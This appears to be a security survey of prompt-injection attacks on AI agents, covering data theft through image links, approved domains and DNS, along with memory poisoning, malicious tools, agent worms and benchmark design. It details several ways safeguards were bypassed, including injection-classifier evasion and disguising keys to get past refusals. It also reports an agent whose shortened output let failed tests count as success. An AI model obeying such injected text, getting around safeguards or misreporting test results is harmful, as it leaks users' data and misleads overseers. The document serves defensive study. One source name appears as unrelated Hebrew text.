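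A rule about approval can miss messages that an agent sends to its own user. Copilot Cowork asks before it writes to other people, but it sends messages to the user's own email or Teams account without asking, and users have no setting to change that. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes an attack that uses only these messages.

1. The user uploads a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, that they found online. Five of its 81 lines are the attacker's.
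2. The user asks for a review of the week's work, and the agent consults the skill.
3. The agent retrieves download links for the user's recent files. Anybody who has one of these links can download the file.
4. The agent sends the user a Teams message that contains images, with the download links inside the images' addresses.
5. The user opens the message, Teams requests the images, and the attacker's server receives the links.

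The message never leaves the user's own account. A user asked to approve it would probably have agreed, since it looks like the summary they requested. When the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7 instead of letting Copilot choose a model, the same five lines leaked more documents, because Opus searched more thoroughly for recent work.

PromptArmor attributes the problem to the product's design rather than a specific bug, and published the attack to warn users. It mentions no fix by Microsoft. Administrators can block downloads from sensitive sites, but staff then can't open files from those sites in Word or Excel either.

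Developers can filter unapproved addresses out of an agent's answers, but the filter has to recognise every way of writing an address. In EchoLeak, an attack that Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot removed links and images written in the usual notation but let through a less common one. Aim Labs sent the injected instructions in an email and got past Copilot's injection classifier by phrasing the email as if it were addressed to the human recipient. So that Copilot would find the email, the researchers filled it with passages that matched likely questions, such as how to arrange a leave of absence. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by June 2025.

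*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each starts with an email that the victim need not open, and Copilot retrieves it when the user makes an ordinary request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image's address in one attack, a link to a saved file in another, and code in the third, despite a documented block on outgoing traffic from the environment where the code ran. Microsoft patched the three paths between 17 September and 15 November.

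Data can also leave through chat programs, because many of them fetch each link in a message to display a preview. Antipov describes how Zenity's work on Agentforce included a link that made Slack contact the attacker's server as soon as the link appeared in a conversation. An agent's developers may know exactly what their own display loads and still have no control over the programs that receive the agent's messages.

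### Approved domains that attackers can also use

The usual defense is to block every domain except those on an approved list. The list keeps data safe only if attackers cannot receive data at any domain on it.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could contact only a short list of domains by default. The list included Anthropic's own developer interface, where any customer can store files. In January 2026 PromptArmor wrote a prompt injection that included the key to an attacker's account there. As Willison explains, the agent used that key to upload the user's files to Anthropic's servers, which the list allowed, and the attacker could then log in and retrieve them.

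Rehberger had found the same weakness in an earlier Claude feature in October 2025. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, his account of it, suggests that the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent runs code) should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A list of permitted domains does not control which account receives the data, and one domain can serve millions of accounts. אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם records that Anthropic restricted access to the file interface after Rehberger's report and tightened Cowork's permissions after PromptArmor's. In June 2026 a similar problem turned up in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which approved the model-sharing site Hugging Face in advance. Anthropic removed that domain from the list.

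According to Willison, the default list of sites that the browser in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, could visit included a service that lets anyone create a web address and see the requests sent to it. In November 2025, PromptArmor used that service to steal cloud login keys, starting from a web page with instructions in almost invisibly small type. Antigravity blocked its file-reading tools from opening the file that held the keys, so the model read it with the command line. Google listed data exfiltration among the product's known issues and said it was working on a fix.

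An attacker doesn't need an account at the approved domain if that domain forwards requests to other sites. EchoLeak's images had to come from an approved address, and Aim Labs found a Microsoft Teams address that would forward a request to any other site. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that data in the newer attack likewise reached the attacker's server through Bing.

### Writing where the attacker can read

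In the next group of cases the agent changes a record inside the organisation's own systems, and the attacker simply looks at it.

Supabase is a database service whose MCP server lets a programmer's agent run queries. General Analysis, a security firm, imagined a company that keeps its support tickets in the same database as its private access tokens. In Willison's summary of the July 2025 demonstration, a programmer asks the agent to list the latest tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read the table of tokens and post its contents as a reply to the ticket. The agent can do both because its account bypasses the database's restrictions on who can see which rows. The customer who wrote the ticket then opens it and finds the company's tokens in the reply.

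The data left the database only when the customer opened their own ticket, which is normal traffic, so a list of approved domains or a block on outgoing connections would not have stopped it. Supabase's documentation recommends running the server in read-only mode, which removes this route because the agent can no longer add the message.

The GitHub case from May 2025, in which an agent published private information in a proposed code change, works in the same way. The attacker opened an issue with a helpful-sounding request to list the author's other projects in a public project's introduction. The user had asked the agent only to look at the open issues. Cato Networks demonstrated the same pattern a month later on Atlassian's MCP server, where the agent could put internal data into a ticket that an outsider had opened. Willison wrote that he didn't know the best fix for GitHub's server.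 He advised requiring a person to confirm any reply from the agent on Atlassian's server that an attacker might see before it is posted.

A write that stays inside the organisation can therefore still expose data, depending on who can read the place it goes to. Suppose the shop's customers can log in and see the delivery notes on their own accounts. An injected ticket from Ann could make the assistant use update_record to copy Ben's address into her delivery notes, where she could read it. The tool would then be an outward sink as well as a way to corrupt records, and the number of theft routes would rise from nine to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. To know which count applies, the shop has to check whether its website shows customers these notes.

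### Domain-name lookups

Before software can contact a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS), which forwards the request to a server that the domain's owner controls. If an agent puts data in front of an attacker's domain name, as though it were a subdomain, the attacker can read the data in the request. This works even if something blocks the connection that was supposed to follow.

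In 2025, Noma Security made Salesforce's Agentforce leak customers' email addresses through an image. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but the registration of one of them had lapsed, so the researchers bought it. Salesforce then corrected the list and introduced a safeguard called Trusted URLs. According to PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk*, this safeguard removes any URL that nobody has marked as trusted from an agent's answer.

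The SalesBleed attacks, which Zenity published in September 2026, began with the same public form that Noma had used. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacks used DNS-based techniques to get company names, deal sizes and other fields past the Trusted URLs safeguard. Antipov adds that the safeguard mishandled certain domain endings and sequences of special characters, and that the agent put the data into an image's address. The accounts are compatible because a browser must look up an image's domain before loading the image. Salesforce had fixed the bypass in August.

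Users cannot always tell from the screen whether data has left. In SalesBleed, Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content, even though the request had already gone out. Antipov notes a similar fault in Kiro, a programming tool, where data could leave before the user pressed the button to allow it.

### MITRE's definition

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains catalogues of attack techniques that security teams use to check which attacks their defences cover. MITRE D3FEND's entry *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086) describes attackers using agent tools "capable of performing write operations" to move data to a location they control, such as an inbox, a document or a server. The data travels in the tool's inputs as part of an action that looks legitimate. MITRE's examples include sending emails, editing documents,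 updating customer records and generating images or videos. The entry also covers malicious tools, including those that change what a legitimate tool sends or where it sends it.

Including documents and customer records is useful because many developers would not think of either as a way for data to leave. However, the definition, read literally, fits some of the six routes much better than others.

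| Route | What makes the request or change | Fit with the wording of AML.T0086 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | An email or chat tool | Full |
| Web address | A search or fetch tool | Poor, because the tool is meant only to read |
| Later image or link | The program that displays the output | Partial: Copilot Cowork wrote a message, but to the user's own account |
| Approved domain | Often an upload from a sandbox | Full for uploads |
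| Shared record | A database or repository tool | Good, if "control" includes a record the attacker can only read |
| DNS lookup | The browser, in SalesBleed | Poor, because displaying the answer is enough |

Someone using MITRE's entry to pick out the tools that write would miss Rovo's tool for opening addresses and Notion's web search. A team could read "write operations" broadly enough to cover any call that transmits information, and MITRE may well intend that. But it is safer to ask who else can see what the model puts into each tool and each program that displays the agent's output.

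D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, normally links an attack to countermeasures through the files, messages and other digital objects the attack touches. It has not yet defined any for this technique.

### What a demonstration can establish

One successful demonstration proves that a route existed in a particular product at a particular time, so developers can no longer dismiss it as theoretical. When the vendor then patches the product, as Microsoft, Salesforce and Anthropic did in cases above, little doubt remains. PromptArmor, Zenity and Cato Networks all sell security products or services, but because an exploit either works or doesn't, their commercial interest is less of a problem than it would be for a statistic.

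These demonstrations don't show how often an attack would work on ordinary users, because researchers choose the wording, the victim's request and the files within reach, and can keep adjusting them until something succeeds. Models often refuse to steal login keys, for example, so in Zenity's 2025 attack on the code editor Cursor, the researchers described a key as a piece of rotten fruit that began with certain letters and asked the agent to find it. Even then, Willison reports only that the agent obeyed "at least some of the time".

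PromptArmor, unusually, reports a success count for its attack on Copilot Cowork, which worked in all five trials. With so few trials, an attack that works only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The trials also began after the user had uploaded the poisoned skill, so they don't measure how many users would upload it. Controlled experiments with many attempts and several models can measure a success rate properly, at least for the attacks they include.

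The number of published exploits is no better a measure of danger. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. One of them, Manifold Security, showed that any other extension in a user's browser could forge a click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. Rehberger alone published a report a day throughout August 2025. These figures depend on how many people are looking and how hard they look, so a product may have no published exploits only because nobody has examined it.

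אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם lists six disclosures about Claude products between October 2025 and July 2026. The exploits used different channels, and each fix closed the one that the researchers had reported. The post argues that new tools create possible channels faster than patches remove them. Six cases don't establish a rate, but the history of Copilot and Agentforce fits the same pattern. This is a reason to prefer general restrictions on outgoing requests, such as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, over a filter for each known trick.

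### Criminal use in 2026

Criminals have started using prompt injection too. In the campaigns that security firms described in 2026, they mostly sought money or passwords, and they never relied on the elaborate methods that researchers have found for getting data out.

Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two attacks that Zscaler found on the open web in July. In both, attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would find their sites, and hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. One site posed as software documentation. It told programming agents that they had to buy a three-dollar licence key to fix an error, and led them through a cryptocurrency payment to the attacker. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat it as the authoritative site.

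Zscaler then tested its own agent against the sites with 26 models. Four made the payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank genuine, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real one. Mascellino gives no figure for how many agents paid outside this test. The payment scam also depends on the agent having a tool that can spend money, which few programming agents need.

An attack on an email assistant can work even if the assistant has no tool that can write or send data. In October Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign whose messages carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, explains that the instructions could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary. The damage would occur when the person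 opened the attachment. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. In another of its real-world examples, hidden text in an invoice added a false task to the assistant's summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda also described a fake maintenance-mode request meant to make a support bot reveal its configuration, and web documentation that could make a programming assistant insert a line of code that sends credentials to the attacker.

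Criminals appear to be preparing more attacks. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security firm ESET saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing prompt injection tools aimed at agents.

None of these reports documents a theft of private data through a company's own agent, and Cato Networks knows of nobody who exploited ReLeak before the patches. This is only mildly reassuring, because such thefts are not easy to notice. Aim Labs could make Copilot leave the malicious email out of its answers. The activity display in Copilot Cowork never showed what the compromised message contained, even when a user clicked on it. A user who reopened the Rovo conversation would find sensible suggestions about tickets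 and no trace of the attack. Rovo is a cloud service, so the request that carried the data out probably never crossed the victim's network, and the victim's firewall would have no record of it.

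## Demonstrations and experiments on corrupted records, memory and code

Downstream corruption is harm that arises when people, programs or later agent sessions rely on something the agent wrongly wrote. An agent can corrupt a record without a tool that sends data out, because the victim's own staff and software spread the damage by using the record.

### How one bad write spreads

Suppose the shop lets update_record change the bank account that receives a customer's refunds. Ben has just returned a coat that cost $120. An attacker opens a ticket whose attachment makes the assistant replace Ben's account number with the attacker's.

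| When | What happens | What the action relies on | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The assistant changes Ben's account number | The attacker's ticket | Restoring the old number |
| Wednesday | The payment program sends $120 | The account number | Getting the money back from a stranger |
| Wednesday | The bookkeeping program marks the refund "paid" | The payment | A correcting entry |
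| Friday | The assistant tells Ben he has his money and closes his complaint | The "paid" mark | Another email, and reopening the complaint |
| Friday | The assistant notes that Ben disputed a completed refund | The "paid" mark | Finding the note and deleting it |
| Next month | An employee refuses Ben's next refund | The note | Reversing the decision |

Every action after Monday was reasonable, given the records. An employee who later discovers the change and restores Ben's account number repairs only the first row. To repair the others, the shop has to know which actions used the wrong number, and a typical change log records who edited a field but not what they had read beforehand.

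Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a very similar case. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice, which contains an attacker's account number, and remember its details. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the money goes to the attacker. The user's request on Tuesday is legitimate, and the agent takes the right steps in the right order. AgentDojo, a common test suite of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, can't detect such delayed attacks because it resets the agent's state between tasks. Girrens and Wang therefore built a version in which later tasks reuse the results of earlier ones.

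Asking several agents to check a payment helps less than one might expect if they all read the same record. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, simulated a finance office with seven specialist agents, where each transfer had to pass policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks. They ran each request twice, once normally and once with a small change such as a swapped account number, and scored how far each agent's output differed between the two runs. They measured the spread of the damage as

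amplification = deviation across all agents ÷ deviation in the attacked agents or channels.

A value of 1 means the damage stayed where the attacker put it. Compromising a single specialist produced the highest amplification, probably in part because of the formula, since an attack on several agents puts more of the damage in the denominator. Corrupting the agents' shared context succeeded most often, and changes that persisted or took effect later did the most damage. In the shop, a fraud check and a compliance check would both pass Ben's refund if they took his account number from the altered record.

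### False values without instructions

A well-trained model may refuse a ticket that tells it to change Ben's account. An attacker can avoid that refusal by supplying only a false value and relying on the user to give the instructions.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, wrote text that a model mistakes for trusted data. In their simplest example, the body of an attacker's email contains text that looks like a second email from a colleague. The email program handles it all as one message, but the model interprets it as two and attributes the second to the colleague.

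- Instruction injection: M(I, T, U + a) ≈ M(I + a, T, U)
- Data injection: M(I, T, U + a) ≈ M(I, T + a, U)

In both cases the attacker can write only to U. In instruction injection, the model treats the attacker's text as if it came from the user, while in data injection it treats the text as if it came from reliable software and continues with the user's task. For example, a ticket in the shop might contain what looks like a customer database entry with a new account number for Ben. If an employee asks the assistant to update Ben's refund details, it follows her request but enters the wrong number.

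Choi and colleagues ran 935 instruction attacks and 108 data attacks on an AgentDojo agent that used GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Without any added defence, 0.2% of the instruction attacks and 49.1% of the data attacks succeeded. A filter trained to recognise injections flagged 326 of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks. Another safeguard, which compared the agent's actions with the user's request, let 94 of the 108 data attacks through because the agent was still doing the user's task.

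The only defense that stopped every data attack tracked where each value had come from, including indirect influences, and blocked risky uses of untrusted values. With this defense, the agent completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. Girrens and Wang's system similarly cut attacks on linked tasks to 0.2% but reduced completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. Much legitimate work depends on outside data, such as the account number printed on an invoice the agent has to pay. Choi and colleagues also tried adding unpredictable codes to the names of data fields so that an attacker could not imitate them. This reduced successful attacks to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks.

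A false value can also come from a tool that appears to work normally. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of data-analysis tools without changing the underlying tables. In one task, an agent had to find the store with the highest revenue, and the tool returned the right amount with the wrong store's name. Rereading the table would have revealed the error, but checking whether the amount was plausible would not. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks running a GPT model, the success rate fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. The tables had only a few rows each, so the agents could easily have checked them.

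When Tao and Yin corrupted only the first result, running the task again helped a lot, even without telling the agent to verify, because the agent got correct data on the second attempt. When they corrupted later results too, agents often checked and still gave the wrong answer. Ben's altered record is like the second case, because the assistant can look up his account number ten times and get the attacker's number every time. The assistant needs a source that the bad write did not change, such as the account Ben used to pay for the coat.

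An attacker may be able to corrupt a record without forging one, by falsely accusing the agent of an error. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after such accusations. For example, a caller might falsely complain that the assistant entered the wrong refund account, and an assistant that accepts complaints too readily might replace the correct account with a wrong one.

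### Memory that outlives the session

Many agents keep a long-term memory of user preferences, facts and past tasks, which they consult in later sessions. An attacker who gets one false entry into this memory doesn't have to reach the agent again. In the shop, the internal notes serve as this memory.

An agent can save an attacker's text in several ways. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four:

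- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The developer has told the agent to save anything useful, and the text looks useful.
- The agent summarises a long session to free up space, and the summary includes the text.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step the attacker added.

Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, with 3,240 cases. Each case gave the agent an ordinary task, such as reading a file or managing a calendar, with an attacker's text in the material. After the session, a second language model judged whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's message. The researchers then started a new session with a question on a related topic and checked whether the memory affected the agent's response.

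| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that put the message in memory | 34% | 67% |
| Saved messages that affected the later session | 17% | 65% |
| Attacks that did both | about 5% | about 43% |

The last row multiplies the two rates for each type of attack and averages the results. Both programs used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and automatically loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison.

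The gap was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, such as a claim in a network guide that staff routinely re-enter their passwords at a certain website. Hermes saved such facts in 65% of attempts and OpenClaw in 8%. The best of four prompt injection detectors caught 84% of attacks that contained telltale signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. Adapting this detector to memory attacks did not improve it.

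These rates may not carry over to a commercial assistant with a stronger model. For email, chat and web tasks, the researchers also put the attacker's text directly in the context, labeled as external data, instead of having the agent fetch it. They deliberately asked a related question in the second session, so the results don't show how often a poisoned memory would come up in everyday use. In the shop, a false note about refunds would come up constantly, but one about gift wrapping might not come up until December.

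An attacker can also rely on the agent's routine record-keeping. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that agents may save corrupted tool results during normal operation, as the shop's ticket-sorting agent would when it wrote its summaries into the notes.

### Tools that corrupt data themselves

In the cases so far, the model makes a bad decision and the tool carries it out correctly. A malicious tool can do damage even if the model makes a good decision. When an agent calls the tool, the tool's code runs with whatever access the agent's account has, and the model receives only what the tool returns.

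*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 things such a tool might do. Five threaten confidentiality, for example by searching for passwords and sending them out. Four threaten availability, for example by encrypting files or wasting computing power. The other four, which are the most relevant here, threaten integrity. A tool can insert false records into an agent's memory or knowledge base, delete records from them, delete local files, or download another program to run. A currency converter could give the right exchange rate while adding a false entry to the shop's refund policy, and nobody reading the conversation would see anything wrong.

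Hu and colleagues had language models write the malicious code, and an automatic checker sent each attempt back until it worked and differed enough from earlier ones. A working tool cost between one and three cents on average with the commercial models they tried. They produced 1,300 tools that did nothing but harm, 100 for each behavior, and hid malicious code in 5,727 real tools from public directories. They then tested malware scanners, code analysis programs and scanners designed for agent tools. These missed many malicious tools and raised many false alarms on harmless ones.

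The study shows how cheaply somebody can produce such tools, but not how many people would install them. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign in which criminals had already planted more than 1,000 malicious skills on ClawHub, a directory for OpenClaw users, mainly to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Reviewing a tool before installing it doesn't guarantee that it will stay safe, since its developer may add malicious code in an update.

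### Code and shared files that other agents read

Programming agents write code that other people run, and many load a shared instruction file at the start of each session. A bad write to the code or the file can affect everyone who works on the project.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated an attack that gets malicious code into a project through Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the programming agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A user asked the agent to review an outsider's proposed change and add it to the project if it was safe. The outsider's description of the change imitated the output of the tool that displays code, and this fake output showed harmless code. The agent mistook it for the result of its own inspection and approved the change, although the real code was malicious. Anyone who then installs the project runs the attacker's code, and restoring the project's earlier version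 doesn't remove it from their machines.

Instruction files can also become wrong through neglect. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), Claude Code worked on a bug in a project whose instruction file named a test folder that no longer existed. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one test command ran no tests. The agent had shortened the command's output in a way that also hid the error code, so the system reported success. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude's Sonnet model, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests, which never happened when the file was correct. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, with some extra work. An error in a shared file doesn't always lead to a wrong result, at least when the agent can discover the problem from the code.

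Agents are less careful with information from their own helpers. Some systems have a main agent that hands parts of a task to sub-agents, which report back. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested main agents with a forged report. They adopted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when the same report arrived as a message from another agent of equal standing. The attack also worked more often when the sub-agent was a weaker model than the main agent, succeeding in 20 of 180 runs in Claude Code and 44 of 180 in Codex. When the two were equally capable, it succeeded in no Claude Code runs and one Codex run. A shop that saves money by having a cheaper model read its tickets for a better one is therefore less protected against this kind of attack.

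An attacker can also inject an instruction that makes an agent copy the instruction somewhere another agent will read it. If that agent also copies it, the instruction spreads like a computer worm, without further help from the attacker. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies worms that spread through memory and other content that agents load automatically. The experiments show that such a worm can work, but because they used controlled test systems, they don't show how far one would spread among real companies.

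The usual arithmetic of epidemics gives a rough idea. If n other agents load each infected file, and each has a probability p of copying the text onward, then one infected agent infects on average

R = n × p

others. The worm dies out if R is below 1 and can grow if R is above it. With ten readers per file and a 5% chance of copying, R is 0.5. With thirty readers it is 1.5, although the model is no more gullible than before. Limiting which agents load a shared file can therefore stop a worm that no filter recognises. The worm study proposes a different restriction, which is to keep whatever an agent wants to remember in a separate, untrusted store. Entries move into trusted memory only in a fixed format that gives them little authority. This makes the memory safer but less useful for recording anything that doesn't fit the format.

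### Corruption without an attacker

Agents also damage data when everyone involved is honest. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this by asking models to change a document and then reverse the change. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original document, so the researchers did not need anyone to write a correct answer for comparison.

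They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, music notation and computer code, and tested 19 models. Each run consisted of ten such pairs, or 20 edits in a row. The score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, sₖ)

where s is the original document, sₖ is the version after k edits, and sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1. The researchers wrote a separate measure for each field. For a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all.

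| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Results varied widely by field. 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

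The damage from GPT 5.4's edits was uneven. A steady loss of 1.7% per edit would produce the same final score, but about 81% of the damage came from pairs of edits that each lost at least ten percentage points, and 45% of its runs had no such failure. A few perfect edits at the start are therefore weak evidence about the next twenty. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it, and a changed figure in a ledger is harder to spot than a missing page.

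Models corrupted longer documents more. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% with documents of 10,000. Giving four OpenAI models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of six points, though the tools were basic and a system built for one kind of document might do better. Models are also improving quickly, with only 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so the exact percentages will become outdated. The irregular pattern of errors still matters to anyone deciding how often to check an agent's work. *DocOps* (2026) found related problems when agents edited files in their native formats. The agents lost track of changes across long tasks and damaged the documents' structure.

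Agents can also write a wrong value and then report that the job is done. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, examined 1,350 runs in which agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The agents declared 1,074 of these runs finished, but in 393 of those (37%) the grid contained a wrong value that the software had confirmed as saved. The confirmation showed only that the software had saved the value, not that the value was right. The shop's database would likewise confirm a mistyped account number for Ben.

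### How corruption differs from theft

Corruption leaves evidence because the false value stays in the record, but people may take a long time to notice it if its effects look normal. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that a small change to a number, or a bias that builds up slowly in memory, was enough to mislead share-trading agents, and that the resulting losses resembled ordinary market noise. Similarly, a shop that expects a few refund complaints every week would see nothing strange in Ben's.

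Unlike a leak, corruption can sometimes be reversed if the old version still exists. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes a system that keeps a copy of each version of an agent's stored context and a protected log of the changes. After an attack, an operator can return the agent to a version known to be good, and the system blocks any attempt to restore the poisoned one.

Restoring only part of a system can create new problems. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) demonstrates this with Hermes, which saves copies of a project's files before changing them. The agent removed malicious code from a file, checked the result and remembered that the file was safe. Rolling back the files then restored the malicious code but left the agent's memory unchanged, so the agent trusted the file. The study also covers effects outside the system that a rollback can't undo, which in Ben's case would include the payment and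 the email.

How well an agent recovers from a wrong saved value also depends on what it is told about the error. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents just after they had saved a wrong value, edited the record of what had happened, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The new agent got 66% of the next few values right when a note identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note contained no useful information. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the first agent seemed to have saved the correct value, the new agent got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history. The rewritten history contained the correct value, but the wrong one was still in the grid, and the new agent had less reason to fix it.

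In a second experiment, the researchers changed the database as well as the history. When a database change had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of tasks if the history showed that it had succeeded and 45% if it showed a failure. When the change had taken effect, they completed 49% if the history showed success and 38% if it showed a failure. An employee who restores Ben's account number should therefore leave a note explaining what was wrong and what she changed, rather than just deleting the assistant's earlier entry.

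### Backups, reconciliation and human checks

Most of these experiments leave out the ways businesses catch errors. In the study by Laban and colleagues, nobody looked at the documents between edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that many working systems include verification steps and human oversight. The laboratory figures are therefore better evidence of what an agent does to data than of what a company would lose.

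The usual controls would help more with some kinds of error than others. A backup protects well against deletion, because somebody soon notices the missing data. It is less useful against a wrong value that has been in the database for six weeks. Restoring the database to its state before the error would also erase six weeks of genuine orders, and if the shop keeps backups for only a month, every copy contains the attacker's account number.

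Reconciliation means comparing two sets of records that should agree. The shop's bookkeeper might compare its list of refunds with its bank statement each month. This would reveal a refund that the program had paid twice or sent to an account other than the one on file. It would not reveal Ben's problem, because both records show $120 going to the account on file. Comparing that account with the one he paid from would reveal it, although some customers have good reasons to use two accounts.

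A person who approves an agent's actions needs more than the agent's own account of them. In the attacks on programming agents, all three products asked the user for permission before running the command, but the reasons they displayed came from the same forged data that had misled the model, so the action looked safe. Claude's browser extension also asked before clicking, but did not say what it was about to click. An employee who sees "Update refund account as the customer requested" will probably approve it. She could catch the fraud by phoning Ben, if she uses a number the assistant has no permission to change.

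## Controlled experiments on how often attacks succeed

A shop deciding whether to install send_reply needs to know how often attacks succeed. Researchers estimate this by running many attacks on an agent in a test environment and counting the successes. The published rates range from under 0.1% to over 90%, so a rate means little unless the reader knows how the test was designed.

### How a test works

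To test the shop's assistant, researchers would build a small copy of the shop with invented customers and write four things:

- a user task, such as finding out whether Ann's parcel has shipped
- planted text, in an attachment that the agent will read during the task
- an attacker's goal, such as changing the email address on Ben's account
- a check, usually a program that looks at the database and the log of tool calls afterwards to see whether the address changed

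The attack success rate is then

attack success rate = attempts that reach the attacker's goal ÷ all attempts.

Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, the test suite that Girrens and Wang extended, in 2024. It pairs every user task in a simulated workplace with every attacker's goal in that workplace. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs in the current version: 560 in an office, 144 in a bank, 140 in travel booking and 105 in Slack. AgentDojo also measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack. An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in one run.

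Checking the state of the simulated environment is a more reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded than reading what the agent wrote. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) chose AgentDojo because its checks can distinguish a working exploit from a hallucinated tool call. Researchers still have to decide what counts as success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict measure, which counts only calls that carry out the attacker's goal with the right arguments, and a relaxed one, which also counts calls with wrong or incomplete arguments. If an injected ticket makes the assistant call update_record with a customer number that doesn't exist, only the relaxed measure counts it. The strict measure better reflects the damage done, but it leaves out cases like this one, in which the model was still misled.

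An attack success rate of zero may only mean that the agent did nothing. In the same study, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but according to the logs, it had often put off financial tasks because the request left out details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. A shop whose assistant scores zero because it hesitates could lose that protection by telling the assistant to ask fewer questions.

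### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) divided attacks into those that harm the user directly and those that steal data. Like AgentDojo, it came with prewritten attack texts. Such texts rarely work on recent models. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) planted plain commands in AgentDojo's environments, and at most 0.1% succeeded for every model and type of goal, except on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, where 13.4% succeeded.

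*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for programming agents. As a baseline, the researchers tried three known injection methods on six agents, with 13 goals such as stealing a service's key or deleting an application's database, and allowed ten attempts per method. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted all of them. Qwen Code and OpenCode were each compromised on one goal with one method, while Gemini CLI was compromised on three to seven goals, depending on the method. The malicious code was plainly visible, and the models often recognised it.

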